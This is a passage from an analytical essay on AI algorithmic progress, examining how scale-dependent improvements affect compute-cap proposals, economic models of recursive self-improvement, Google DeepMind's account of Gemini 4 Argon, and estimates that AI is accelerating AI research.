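Forethought draws a stronger conclusion from scale-dependent improvements. If the multipliers from these improvements grew mainly because compute grew, then past rates overstate what algorithms would achieve at fixed compute. This matters for a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After five years, a run at the cap would match one that needed 243 times as much compute at the start.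 With the 13-month halving time that Forethought derives for fixed compute, the factor would be about 25. That halving time applies at $10^{18}$ FLOP and may be wrong for runs a million times larger. Still, the cap would probably last longer than its designers expected. Forethought concludes that restrictions on algorithmic research would then be less necessary.

One reply is that researchers do not need large runs to discover an improvement that works best in large runs. The first tests of the Transformer and mixture of experts used only around $10^{19}$ FLOP, and OpenAI predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of its compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* allows for this, because it classifies an advance by the scale at which its benefits appear, not the scale at which researchers found it. This is a strong reply to the claim that a shortage of experimental compute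 would stop discoveries. It is much weaker evidence that progress would continue under a cap on training runs, since a laboratory could discover such an improvement and still be unable to use it at the scale where it works best.

Another reply is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large budgets because they expected budgets to grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a lasting compute limit they might look for better ways to use small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change. If it raised algorithmic progress in the first example from 0.40 to 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, freezing training compute would slow overall progress by 40%. The argument is plausible, but nobody can tell from past data how many such algorithms exist, because few laboratories with large research budgets have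 had a reason to look for them.

Forethought acknowledges that scale-dependence could move a forecast in either direction. If each level of compute makes a different set of improvements available, the improvements found so far are little evidence of what the next level will offer. Freezing compute at $10^{32}$ FLOP might leave researchers far more to discover than freezing it at $10^{27}$.

A plan called *AI 2040* proposes holding back algorithms while compute grows. Scale-dependence also makes this harder, because an idea that takes skill to recognize in a small experiment can be obvious in a large one. Forethought's reasoning implies that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at current budgets, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000.

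### The symmetry assumption in economic models

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an economic model to examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or compute, as better AI systems find better algorithms. The answer depends on how much capability rises when algorithms improve, but scaling studies measure the response to compute instead. The paper therefore assumes that algorithmic efficiency ($A$) and training compute ($T$) affect capability through their product, $A \times T$, so that a 1% increase in either has the same effect.

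The paper measures capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research} \times \text{effect of algorithms on capability} > 1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. The paper assumes that both triple each year, so this term is 1. The last term is about 6.5, a figure taken from the effect of compute. The middle term would then have to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. A rough calculation from Anthropic engineers' reports of their own productivity gives 9%, and according to the paper, even that is too high for the period it covers.

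Symmetry holds only if algorithmic progress is scale-free, meaning that an improvement has the same multiplier at every compute budget. The paper acknowledges the evidence against this. If a better algorithm needs more compute to show its full benefit, then at fixed compute the last term is below 6.5 and the threshold is above 15%. If the term were half of 6.5, the threshold would double.

The rate of algorithmic progress raises the same problem. The paper uses threefold a year but also cites an estimate of 1.5-fold at small scale. With 1.5-fold, the return to research would fall from 1 to 0.37, and the threshold would be 2.7 times as high. Estimates of whether an acceleration could sustain itself therefore depend on how past multipliers vary with scale.

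The paper recommends estimating algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would help separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute. It also proposes giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would be only opinions, but they would estimate the effect of further changes to each input and how the two inputs interact, which a forecast of a cut requires.

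### Google DeepMind's account of Gemini 4 Argon

Laboratories have better data than outsiders and sometimes explain their own gains. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, on the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that more compute and organizational investment had put its Gemini 4 Argon model above trend on the company's internal capability index. The index had otherwise risen steadily. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it notes that some parts of the work are becoming automated, with humans still involved.

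More compute is a plausible explanation, but the capability trend already reflects years of growth in compute. Extra compute can explain Argon's above-trend score only if Argon received more than the usual increase. To support the claim, we would need at least the training compute of Argon and its predecessors, a measurement of how much capability improves with compute when the recipe is fixed, and how far models normally fall from the trend. The most direct test would be to train a model with Argon's recipe but only as much compute as the usual increase would have provided. If that model scored on the trend, the extra compute was necessary for Argon's above-trend score, though part of the gain might still depend on the new recipe.

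Public scores cannot replace that test. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Argon 53 points on its index, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Argon was Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in over seven months, so the class of model changed along with everything else. It also averaged 62,000 tokens per task, so some of its gain may come from longer answers.

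"Organizational investment", such as hiring people or merging teams, improves a model only by leading to better algorithms, data or post-training, or to better use of the chips. Adding its share to theirs would therefore count the same gain twice. Help from AI systems also works through these other inputs, so even a complete division of Argon's gain among compute, algorithms, data and post-training would not show how much of it depended on AI assistance.

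Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, based on an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate as roughly a doubling of the earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration probably due to AI.

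"Most of the acceleration" means most of the increase in speed, not most of the progress. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.4 times the old rate. Removing the AI systems would therefore slow current progress by 30%, if the laboratory did nothing to compensate and its other inputs worked just as well without them.
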